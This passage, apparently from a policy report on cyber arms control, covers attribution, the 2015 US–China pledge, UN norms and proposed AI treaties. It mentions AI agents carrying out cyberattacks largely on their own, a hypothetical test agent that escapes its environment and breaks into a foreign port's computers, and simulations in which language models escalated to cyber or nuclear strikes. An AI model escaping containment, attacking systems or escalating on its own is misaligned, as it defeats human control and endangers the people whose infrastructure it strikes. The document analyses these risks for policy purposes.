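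The penalty follows only if the victim notices the violation, establishes who was responsible and is then willing to act. Multiplying the three chances gives p. In the invented cases below, cheating gains the state $100 million and the penalty costs it $300 million.

| Case | Victim notices | Victim identifies the culprit | Victim punishes | p | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
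| Weak attribution | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% | $60 million | Yes |
| Strong attribution | 80% | 90% | 50% | 36% | $108 million | No |
| Perfect attribution, little will to punish | 80% | 100% | 25% | 20% | $60 million | Yes |

Better attribution (identifying who carried out an operation and for whom) changes the outcome in the second case but not in the last, because there the victim rarely acts on what it knows.

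Poor attribution also means that victims may punish a state that kept the agreement. If a compliant state runs a 5% risk of this, it can expect to lose $15 million even without cheating. In the strong-attribution case, cheating would then add only $93 million to its expected losses, less than the $100 million it would gain.

Governments cannot put such exact figures on secrets or sanctions, but the condition implies that an agreement must raise the chance of punishment, raise the penalty, or cover only conduct from which states gain little.

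### How investigators identify attackers

Investigators rarely find one decisive clue, so they combine several. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), an American security company's study of Chinese hacking, explains how the company's analysts do this. They compare an intruder's tools with those from earlier break-ins, note the hours at which the intruder works, look for slips such as a language setting left in the malware, and ask who would want the stolen data. An attacker can fake any of these clues, but faking all of them consistently for years is difficult.

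Linking a group of hackers to a government is harder. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it thought were based in China or served the state's interests, and believed they included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. It doubted that the government directed them all to the same degree.

With enough time and money, investigators can usually identify who was behind a major attack. The victim must then persuade other governments, as Borghard and Lonergan note, and it may have to reveal its own spying to do so. If this takes years, any penalty comes long after the attacker has benefited.

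A model can write comments in any language, so comments like the Russian ones in exploit_agent's code will become less reliable clues to who wrote it. Free agent software makes different attackers' methods look alike. However, attackers who use a hosted model instead of an open-weight one leave a record with its developer, which is how Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail.

Security companies could help enforce cyber agreements because they see break-ins in many countries. Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, argued that their intelligence might make these agreements workable. The best test so far of whether states keep a cyber promise relied heavily on such intelligence.

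### The US–China pledge of 2015

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack foreign firms for trade secrets to help their own companies compete, or knowingly support others who did. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) lists the other terms: each side would answer the other's requests for help with investigations, a hotline would be set up for disputes over those requests, and ministers would meet twice a year to discuss cybercrime. The pledge was not legally binding and provided for no inspectors or penalties.

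The U.S.-China agreement also did not restrict ordinary spying. In *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a note for the US Congress, Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) wrote that China appeared to accept for the first time the American distinction between spying for national security and stealing for commercial benefit. The United States gave up little, because it had long maintained that it did not steal secrets for its companies.

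Pressure on China had been building for more than two years. In 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of commercial theft to a unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking, the first such case against another state's personnel. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on hackers and those who profited from their hacking, and just before the visit newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to use it. The United States was trying to make L, in the compliance condition, look large.

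There had been talk of a more ambitious deal. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, discussed a possible promise that neither country would be the first to cripple the other's critical civilian infrastructure in peacetime. Its author had proposed such a rule in 1999 but saw obvious problems. The promise would apply only in peacetime, which would end with any attack that started a war, and neither side could tell whether the other was spying or preparing an attack. The terms the White House published contain no such promise. They cover theft, and for other conduct they only welcome voluntary norms that UN experts had written that summer.

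The pledge spread quickly. According to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, China made a similar deal with Britain within a month, and the Group of Twenty (G20), the forum of large economies, accepted the norm in November 2015. The Chinese and American ministries had held two rounds of talks by June 2016, and the hotline was working by August.

### Why the break-ins fell

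The number of detected break-ins did fall. FireEye examined 262 successful intrusions by the 72 groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 at American organisations and 80 elsewhere. By Segal's account of the figures, the groups had about 60 compromises under way in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FedScoop reported that the decline sped up shortly before and after the announcement, which suggests the pledge or the preparations for it had some effect. FireEye suspected that the Chinese side might have arranged a lull to avoid embarrassment during Xi's visit.

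American pressure is one explanation for the earlier start, since the charges against the five officers came in May 2014. Another is Xi's campaign against corruption, which made it dangerous for military hackers to steal for private profit using the army's equipment after hours, as some had been doing. Xi was also bringing cyber operations under tighter central control. The largest change, a new military force that absorbed the army's cyber units, came only in December 2015, so it cannot have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

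Former officials cited in MIT Technology Review's *The decline in Chinese cyberattacks* raised another possibility, that purely commercial theft had never been much of a priority for China's central leadership. If so, Xi gave up something he valued little, and the pledge is weaker evidence of whether a state would give up operations that matter to it.

The decline may also have been smaller than it looked. FireEye could count only the intrusions that it or its customers found, and better hackers are harder to find. Segal quotes the former National Security Agency official Dave Aitel as saying, "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING". Some groups may also have changed targets. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

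FireEye's count also mixed commercial theft with other spying, which the pledge didn't cover. The two are hard to separate. Stolen navigation software, for example, can help both an airline supplier and an air force. Proving a violation requires knowing what the thief's government did with the data.

On this evidence, American pressure and Chinese politics probably did more than the text of the pledge. The Hill's *China’s anti-hacking pledge put to the test* found that most experts gave the deal some credit but could not say how much. That seems fair, because the pressure and the pledge were parts of the same negotiation.

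### The relapse

The United States had good evidence of violations by 2018. Goldsmith and Williams note that several thefts described in US indictments from 2017 and 2018 happened after the pledge. In December 2018, prosecutors charged two more Chinese nationals for a twelve-year campaign in which they allegedly worked with China's Ministry of State Security. By then, US officials were reporting that commercial theft was back at full strength.

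The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018) summarised a review by researchers in the United States, Germany and Australia, who judged that China was clearly or probably breaking its promises to all three countries. The hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at avoiding detection. The American evidence was the strongest. For Germany, the review cited yearly losses of €55 billion, but that figure covers all espionage, not just China's.

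Chinese hacking has since become more frequent and more sophisticated, according to the German research institute MERICS (2023). The Strategist's *Economic cyber-espionage* (2025) reported that cyber operations against private companies by all states, not only China, had quadrupled since 2015. It also found that most of the reported cases had shifted from rich countries to emerging economies. None of those emerging economies' governments had objected publicly, and Indonesia, India and Brazil left the subject off the agenda when they chaired the G20.

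The compliance condition helps to explain the relapse. A US commission estimated in 2013 that theft of American intellectual property cost $300 billion a year, with China responsible for 50% to 80%. The estimate covered more than hacking and measured American losses rather than Chinese gains, but the gains were clearly large. Meanwhile, the penalty shrank. Goldsmith and Williams considered the indictments a tiny penalty because hackers who stayed in China would never stand trial. By the end of 2018, the United States had not imposed the threatened sanctions on China for commercial theft. According to the *Washington Post*, the Treasury secretary blocked one proposal for fear of derailing trade talks.

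This resembles the last case in the table above. American investigators could name individual officers, so attribution was not the main weakness. The government decided that the drawbacks of punishing China were too great, for reasons unrelated to cyber operations.

AI would make it harder today to judge whether a state had kept the same promise. When an agent can copy whatever it finds with little effort, the choice of data is weaker evidence of the theft's purpose. The 2025 campaign targeted technology companies and chemical manufacturers as well as government agencies, but Anthropic did not establish whether the stolen data was meant for spies or for Chinese firms. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) had already warned that the norm's ambiguity left it unclear whether some acts were violations.

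### Voluntary norms at the United Nations

The experts' report that Obama and Xi welcomed in 2015 contains eleven norms for states. Under one, states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. Under others, states should not harm other countries' emergency response teams or let attackers use their territory, and should encourage people to report vulnerabilities. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the report, but the norms are voluntary.

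The infrastructure norm has wide gaps. It applies only to activity that already breaks international law, which leaves open the difficult question of which cyber operations do. It also doesn't restrict preparing an attack. The first serious violation came within months, in December 2015, when hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia had been one of the 20 countries whose experts wrote the norms.

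UN members have spent the years since then mostly on procedure and interpretation. In July 2025, a working group open to all members agreed on a final report that kept the norms voluntary and proposed a permanent forum. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the General Assembly endorsed the report in resolution 80/16. The forum, called the Global Mechanism, replaces a series of temporary groups that began in 2004.

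States can use the Global Mechanism to discuss threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for countries with weak defences. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. According to Global Partners Digital (2026), a group that follows digital policy, it runs in five-year cycles, each with two phases of two years followed by a review conference. Each year it has one plenary week and another week for two specialised groups.

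Its first year has been slow. The organisational session in March 2026 ended without an agreed agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. Iran and Russia had asked for changes. The first full session took place in July, and the specialised groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December.

Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the July session, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Russia has wanted a treaty for many years. It proposed a ban on cyber weapons in 2009, which the United States rejected, and in 2011 it joined China and two Central Asian states in submitting a code of conduct. Western governments suspect that such proposals would legitimise censorship and constrain them more than Russia. Russia's conduct in Ukraine gives them another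 reason for doubt.

### Rules for sellers and criminals

Governments have agreed to more when the rules apply mainly to others. The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in February 2024, deals with companies that sell spyware and other hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments supported. They promised, among other things, to control exports of such tools, avoid irresponsible sellers and supervise their own agencies' use. The code is voluntary and allows for lawful government use of these tools.

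The code relies on governments' influence over sellers, which is strong as long as few companies can find and package good exploits. A government that can produce its own exploits with a downloaded model needs sellers less, so the code's other supporters have less influence over it. The code may still help against agencies that lack the staff to run such a model.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is the only one of these recent agreements written as binding law. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Others can sign until 31 December 2026. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification and binds only states that ratify it.

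Those states must criminalise acts including unauthorised access to computers, interference with data, and online fraud. They must also help one another collect electronic evidence, which could matter when agents attack victims in many countries within hours. The convention also covers making or keeping hacking tools with intent to commit such a crime, but it exempts authorised testing. Human rights groups and technology companies objected that governments could misuse its surveillance powers and that it protects security researchers poorly.

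An older treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, imposes similar duties, but China and Russia never joined. Neither convention limits what a state's own spies or soldiers may do abroad. Both can still affect state operations indirectly, because sheltering hackers is more awkward for a government that has promised to prosecute them. Whether it prosecutes those who are useful to it still depends on the same calculation of gains and penalties.

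| Agreement | What it asks of states | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US–China pledge (2015) | Do not steal commercial secrets to help companies | Political promise |
| UN norms (2015) | Do not damage critical infrastructure or shelter attackers | Voluntary |
| Pall Mall code (2025) | Control sales of hacking tools and supervise their use | Voluntary |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Prosecute hackers and share evidence | Binding on states that ratify, once in force |

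Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, sees this as part of a wider pattern. She contrasts weapons such as chemical arms, which are subject to binding treaties, with information technologies, which are subject to informal arrangements at best. She argues that people find the harm from information technologies less tangible, so leaders feel less urgency to give up an advantage. The contrast is slightly overstated, since the international rules on radio frequencies, for example, are a binding treaty. But those rules leave military radio largely free, which supports her view of what states are willing to limit.

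### The case for a convention on use

Supporters of a binding convention accept most of these facts but think states could still do better. Many chemicals and germs have civilian uses, and states cannot stop the underlying knowledge from spreading, yet nearly all states have accepted bans on using them as weapons. The article in Communications of the ACM presents this precedent as a reason for hope, since violations have been few.

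The most developed version of the proposal would ban certain uses of cyber weapons, such as attacks on civilian targets or first use in a conflict, rather than limit what states may own. Verification would require only establishing who was responsible after an attack, not counting exploits or searching government networks. Rules about conduct would also not go out of date with each new tool. The bans on poison in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 have outlasted several generations of weapons.

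An international body would investigate attacks on behalf of all members. The model is the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring system, which has 337 planned facilities. Its data and analysis are available to countries that could never build such a network. A joint finding would be more believable than an accusation by one government, particularly after the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Members could authorise a proportionate response together and share the burden of punishing the attacker. States that joined would get help with their defences and with recovery after an attack, and those that repeatedly let attackers use their territory would face penalties.

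The proposal would raise all three of the chances that make up p in the compliance condition. It would also settle a question that existing law leaves open. The Tallinn Manual, a study by lawyers sponsored by a NATO centre, concludes that a cyber operation that kills people or destroys property can count as a use of force. It reports no consensus on operations that cause severe harm without physical damage, such as wiping a country's bank records.

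The Chemical Weapons Convention offers limited encouragement for a cyber agreement. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and in 2020 the treaty's investigators concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Members had by then empowered investigators to name culprits, much as supporters of a cyber convention propose. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for such an act. The ban on chemical weapons also rests partly on a very old revulsion at poison, which few people feel about malware.

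The 2015 pledge was already a rule on use, so checking compliance did not require counting exploits or searching networks. It failed mainly because the United States chose not to punish violations that it could attribute. A joint investigative body would not have eased Washington's fear of losing a trade deal. Collective punishment might have helped, but other countries would have had to accept some of the risk of Chinese retaliation.

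Still, we cannot conclude from the record that a well-designed convention would fail, because states have never tried one. Their unwillingness to try is evidence for premise 6, and even supporters of a convention suspect that opposition from powerful, mainly Western states may be the greatest obstacle. Some supporters argue that the United States should lead now, while it is strong enough to shape the rules, as it did with nuclear technology in the 1950s and 1960s. Open-weight models make that argument more urgent, but a government that believes it is ahead may prefer to use its advantage.

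Premise 6 is strongest for spying and preparations for war, where G is large and states have not accepted even a voluntary ban. It is weaker where a state gains little from the forbidden act. Most governments have nothing to gain from shutting down a foreign hospital in peacetime or from break-ins by runaway agents, so even a modest penalty might be enough to make them keep a promise. American officials were ready to discuss such break-ins with China in 2026.

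## What proposed AI agreements say about cyber

If the argument against cyber agreements is right, AI agreements will either fail or leave cyber out. Published proposals for AI agreements are one way to test the second possibility, since people often claim that these proposals usually exclude cyber.

A proposal may exclude cyber and explain why, never mention it, or address a different subject, such as autonomous weapons or large training runs. Only an explicit exclusion is good evidence that the authors thought cyber too hard to control. Some proposals include cyber, but in a narrow form.

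### Arguments for leaving cyber out

Explicit arguments for leaving cyber out of an AI agreement are rare. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) comes closest to making one. Péczeli, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, thinks binding treaties could still work for some new weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, which states can cap because they can count them. She thinks "AI and other cyber capabilities" mostly resist such treaties because they are dual-use, states cannot effectively verify limits on them, and governments lack the political will.

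These reasons closely match premises 2, 5 and 6. But Péczeli applies them to AI as a whole, so they count against any binding AI treaty, whether or not it covers cyber. She also sees many uses for informal agreements in both fields. For instance, states could promise not to launch cyber operations of any kind against one another's nuclear forces or the systems that command them.

Borghard and Lonergan, among others, make the more detailed case against cyber agreements, but they discuss treaties on cyber weapons, not AI treaties. Someone drafting an AI treaty could still use their argument as a reason to leave out cyber.

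Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, would postpone AI arms control in general. They argue that it may be too early because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. They also think inspectors lack the tools. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, but no comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do.

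### Proposals on military AI

Lamberth and Scharre hardly mention cyber in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They list cyber security among the areas that scholars have begun to study, and note that large models could help people launch cyberattacks. They propose no limit on such attacks and do not explain why. More broadly, they think states cannot ban military AI altogether but could ban specific uses.

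Their four methods of checking would all work poorly for an agent that attacks computers:

- Inspectors could examine the software, but its owner could change it after they left.
- States could limit visible features such as size or payload, which an attack agent does not have.
- States could regulate behaviour that others can observe, such as how an unmanned ship approaches other vessels. The victim of a cyberattack may notice it late or never.
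- States could restrict chips, but this works much better against training a model than against running one.

The US State Department's Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued in February 2023, lists good practices that Washington hoped other governments would adopt. It covers military AI in general, so it would apply to an army's attack agent, but it has no separate rule for cyber operations. The guideline that Péczeli quotes requires human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This restricts what a government does with its own AI but does not forbid a cyberattack on a rival's warning system.

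Other talks leave cyber out because of their subject. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers, have spent more than a decade discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Software that shuts down a power grid may cause deaths, but only indirectly, so most cyber operations fall outside the talks regardless of how hard they would be to control.

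In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle covers only that decision, not cyber operations.

### Draft treaties on advanced AI

Other proposals deal with how developers train very capable models. The agreement that Daley analysed in War on the Rocks, for example, would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. It would not restrict how anyone used the finished models.

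Miotti (2023) drafted a much stricter treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It would ban AI systems that took more than 10^24 computing operations to develop. None of its obligations mentions cyberattacks, but the ban covers the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of such systems by soldiers and civilians alike, so a government that obeyed it could not have one to use for cyber operations.

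The limit is low by current standards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times as many operations to train. Miotti's treaty would therefore probably cover all the leading coding models of 2026. Although it never mentions AI-enabled cyber operations, it would restrict them more than any other proposal discussed here. But it would also take the same models away from programmers.

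Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, but it would let people keep using existing models. It would also leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, unmonitored. Sixteen H100s running a comparable model could repeat the April 2026 OpenBSD search in about 19 days.

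The draft would limit training so that governments stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Once such a model exists, according to the draft, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would require more invasive checks. This argument is about superintelligence, which is far more dangerous than a model that can break into networks. But it also applies to cyber operations, because models that can run much of an attack already exist.

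The draft mentions cyber operations mostly as something governments may do. The parties would check one another's compliance partly through their own intelligence gathering, which the draft defines to include "cyber" alongside satellites. They would also promise not to interfere with such monitoring if it is consistent with international law. A government that found a foreign intruder in a data centre's network might then have to consider whether removing the intruder would break the agreement.

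If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, the article on enforcement allows parties to take "protective actions", including cyber operations to sabotage the work. These must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, and the government responsible must explain them publicly as soon as security permits. Other parties may not retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as a precedent.

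In an arrangement that Fujimoto and Benz likewise count as arms control, rivals sabotage any state that tries to dominate AI. Such proposals give governments a reason, largely unrelated to spying, to keep their cyber options. A state that relies on cyber operations to enforce an AI agreement cannot easily give them up in the same agreement.

Scher and colleagues do suggest one limit on cyberattacks, in an appendix describing steps that could lead to their treaty. They call these steps a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, including power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and election systems. Later, they would set up secure communication between their senior AI and cybersecurity officials.

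The "no first use" promise would allow spying, preparation and retaliation, as well as attacks in which AI played only a small part. A government accused of breaking it could claim that people had carried out most of the attack, or that the other side had struck first.

### Red lines for autonomous attacks

Two public statements name cyberattacks more directly. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines that no AI system should cross. One was that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

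This red line applies to what a system can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. The rule is clear in principle but strict in practice. Agents did much of the work in the data thefts of 2026, so a strict regulator might conclude that several general-purpose models had already crossed the line. A lenient regulator could reply that people still chose the targets.

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, leaving the choice of red lines to the governments. One example the organisers gave was a ban on the uncontrolled release of agents that can attack and disrupt critical infrastructure. Such a rule would regulate developers' conduct, so a company could keep a capable model if it controlled access. It is less clear whether the rule would forbid a release such as GLM-5.3, because a downloaded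 model becomes an attack agent only after someone adds tools and instructions.

| Proposal | What decides the case | Treatment of cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Péczeli | AI and cyber mostly resist formal treaties | Formal limits rejected with reasons; informal pledge on nuclear command |
| Lamberth and Scharre | Cyber security is an area for study | No rule proposed |
| US declaration (2023) | Good practice for military AI in general | No separate rule |
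| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Lethal weapons that select and attack targets | Mostly outside the subject |
| Biden–Xi principle (2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Outside the subject |
| Miotti | Ban on possessing and using models above 10^24 operations | Not named, but the ban would cover strong coding models |
| Scher and colleagues | Early "no first use" pledge; later articles on monitoring and enforcement | Some attacks limited, others authorised |
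| Beijing statement (2024) | No AI able to carry out seriously harmful attacks alone | Included as a limit on ability |
| Call for red lines (2025) | Organisers' example of uncontrolled release | Included as an example |

The claim that AI proposals usually exclude cyber is therefore too strong. None of these proposals calls for an AI agreement that covers everything except cyber, and several want some limit on cyberattacks. The claim is closer to the truth for rules that come with inspections, because the proposals that limit cyberattacks do so through a promise or a statement of principle and apply their detailed checks only to chips and training. This selection of proposals is too small to show how common each approach is.

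### The US–China talks of 2026

Governments have so far agreed to less than these authors propose. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the American and Chinese plans of 2026 as confidence-building measures, which may lower the risk of accidental escalation. She does not consider them arms control because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no enforcement or verification.

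At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to begin new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials supported the talks partly because Washington could learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities from them. That possibility also gave China a reason to be careful about what it said.

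In early September, a single anonymous source told Reuters that the United States wanted to use talks with China to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. The source said Washington had also floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent attacks, according to the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. A White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September, when the talks were supposed to take place. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) cites a separate Nikkei report that Washington would raise AI-directed cyberattacks. These reports describe what American officials wanted to discuss, not commitments by either country.

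Experts from both countries published more specific proposals that month. They belonged to a dialogue that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the ideas of two participants:

- Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.
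- Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, and protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

Neither government publicly endorsed these proposals.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a simpler arrangement to Chinese officials in New York, under which the two countries would alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out American export controls on chips, which the two countries have long disputed.

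Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House said they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and to set up a channel to communicate about incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's statement also announced the channel and a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. The Chinese statement, as Lonergan quotes it, called for the two countries to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". That wording could cover cyberattacks, but it does not mention them or forbid either government to carry them out.

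*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what one side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

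After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports no term specific to cyber. A large cyberattack by an army might count as a major military operation, but spying by an intelligence agency probably would not.

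The condition is also easy to meet. A government could run an operation like the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, in which Claude did most of the work, and truthfully say that a human was involved. Bessent did not present the understanding as a limit on competition. In the same interview, he called American labs' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

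### What an incident channel could do

An incident channel avoids most of the obstacles to a ban. Governments do not have to define a cyber weapon, open their networks to inspectors, or give up any operation they want to carry out. In the simplest version, each government only promises to warn the other when something goes wrong.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese port's computers. If the company notices, it can tell the US government, which can tell the Chinese government when the break-in began and how to recognise the agent. The port can then remove the agent, and Chinese officials have a reason not to treat the break-in as an American attack. The warning is particularly useful if the two countries are already in a crisis.

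Each step can fail. Reuters warned of groups of agents that act undetected for months, and Washington cannot report an incident it does not know about. A domestic law requiring companies to report such break-ins quickly would help the channel work. Washington might also hesitate to share the details if the agent had used a zero-day that American spies were using too. Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the warning.

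Experience with existing hotlines is discouraging. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials refused to answer their American counterparts' calls in February 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that Chinese officials will not talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. An automated attack can be over in hours, so a slow channel could not stop the agent, though it could still help prevent later retaliation.

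Because the channel restricts no operation, it would not restrain spies, saboteurs or criminals. It is better suited to break-ins by runaway agents.

### Self-policing by laboratories

If laboratories policed themselves, governments would not have to inspect one another, because laboratories already watch how customers use the models they host. Sharing information would also help, because each laboratory sees only part of an attack. If American and Chinese laboratories exchanged details of banned accounts and stolen access keys, criminals would find it harder to switch from one laboratory to another.

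A Chinese laboratory, however, is unlikely to tell an American rival that Chinese intelligence has misused its model, and an American laboratory would not report an operation by the NSA. The companies also have commercial reasons to distrust each other. In June, according to The Jerusalem Post, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable to help build its K3 model. Details of how a company detects misuse could help a competitor copy its model's abilities without being detected.

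Self-policing also has no outside check, so a laboratory could withhold its findings and claim it had none. Because the arrangement would not cover open-weight models, it would mainly restrain criminals and less careful spies who use hosted ones.

### Human control over attack agents

Limits on unattended attack agents would only slightly restrict what states may do. Sisson's rule would let a government attack a power grid as long as a person gave the order. The rule is easier to accept than a ban on such attacks, because governments generally want to decide for themselves when to start a conflict. It also does not require defining a forbidden model, because it applies to how an attack begins.

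Jiang worries most about speed. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which five language models played national decision-makers and could choose cyberattacks or nuclear strikes. All five tended to escalate. A game is weak evidence about real conflicts, and these models were older ones such as GPT-4, but a later study of 12 newer models had similar results.

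The main difficulty is checking whether an officer approved an attack or an AI agent started it alone. The victim sees the same commands in either case. The attacker could show its records, but it could have written them after the attack. Lamberth and Scharre make a similar point about limits on AI in nuclear command, where a rival probably could not observe whether a government was keeping to them.

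Accidents are another danger. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states struggle to keep rules they can break by mistake. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London, after which Britain bombed Berlin and both sides abandoned restraint in bombing cities. An AI agent that attacked a power grid without orders could have a similar effect. Rules on human control would therefore work better alongside an incident channel, through which a government could at least admit such a mistake.

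Jiang proposes a shared definition of human control. Without one, one government might require a person to approve each target while another lets a person approve a month-long campaign in advance, and both could say that a human was in control. Even a definition that required approval of each target would not restrict spying, human-ordered attacks, or criminals who run systems such as exploit_agent.

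Péczeli's pledge on nuclear command is stricter because it forbids every kind of cyber operation against a small set of targets. The victim would not need to work out whether an intruder was spying or preparing an attack, as investigators had to with Volt Typhoon, since either would break the pledge. But governments would have to give up valuable intelligence about each other's nuclear forces, and they would still have to detect any violation.

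Péczeli accepts that states could hardly verify the pledge and would rely on the threat of a response in kind. But such a response would be another intrusion into nuclear command systems, which the pledge is meant to prevent. Borghard and Lonergan point out that a state may lack the access or resources to respond effectively at the time, and that a late response deters less.

The two sides would also have to agree which computers the pledge would protect. Fujimoto and Benz note that the US military plans to integrate nuclear command into the network that links its other forces. A pledge covering the whole network would forbid much ordinary military spying, while a narrower one might require each government to tell its rival which systems mattered most.
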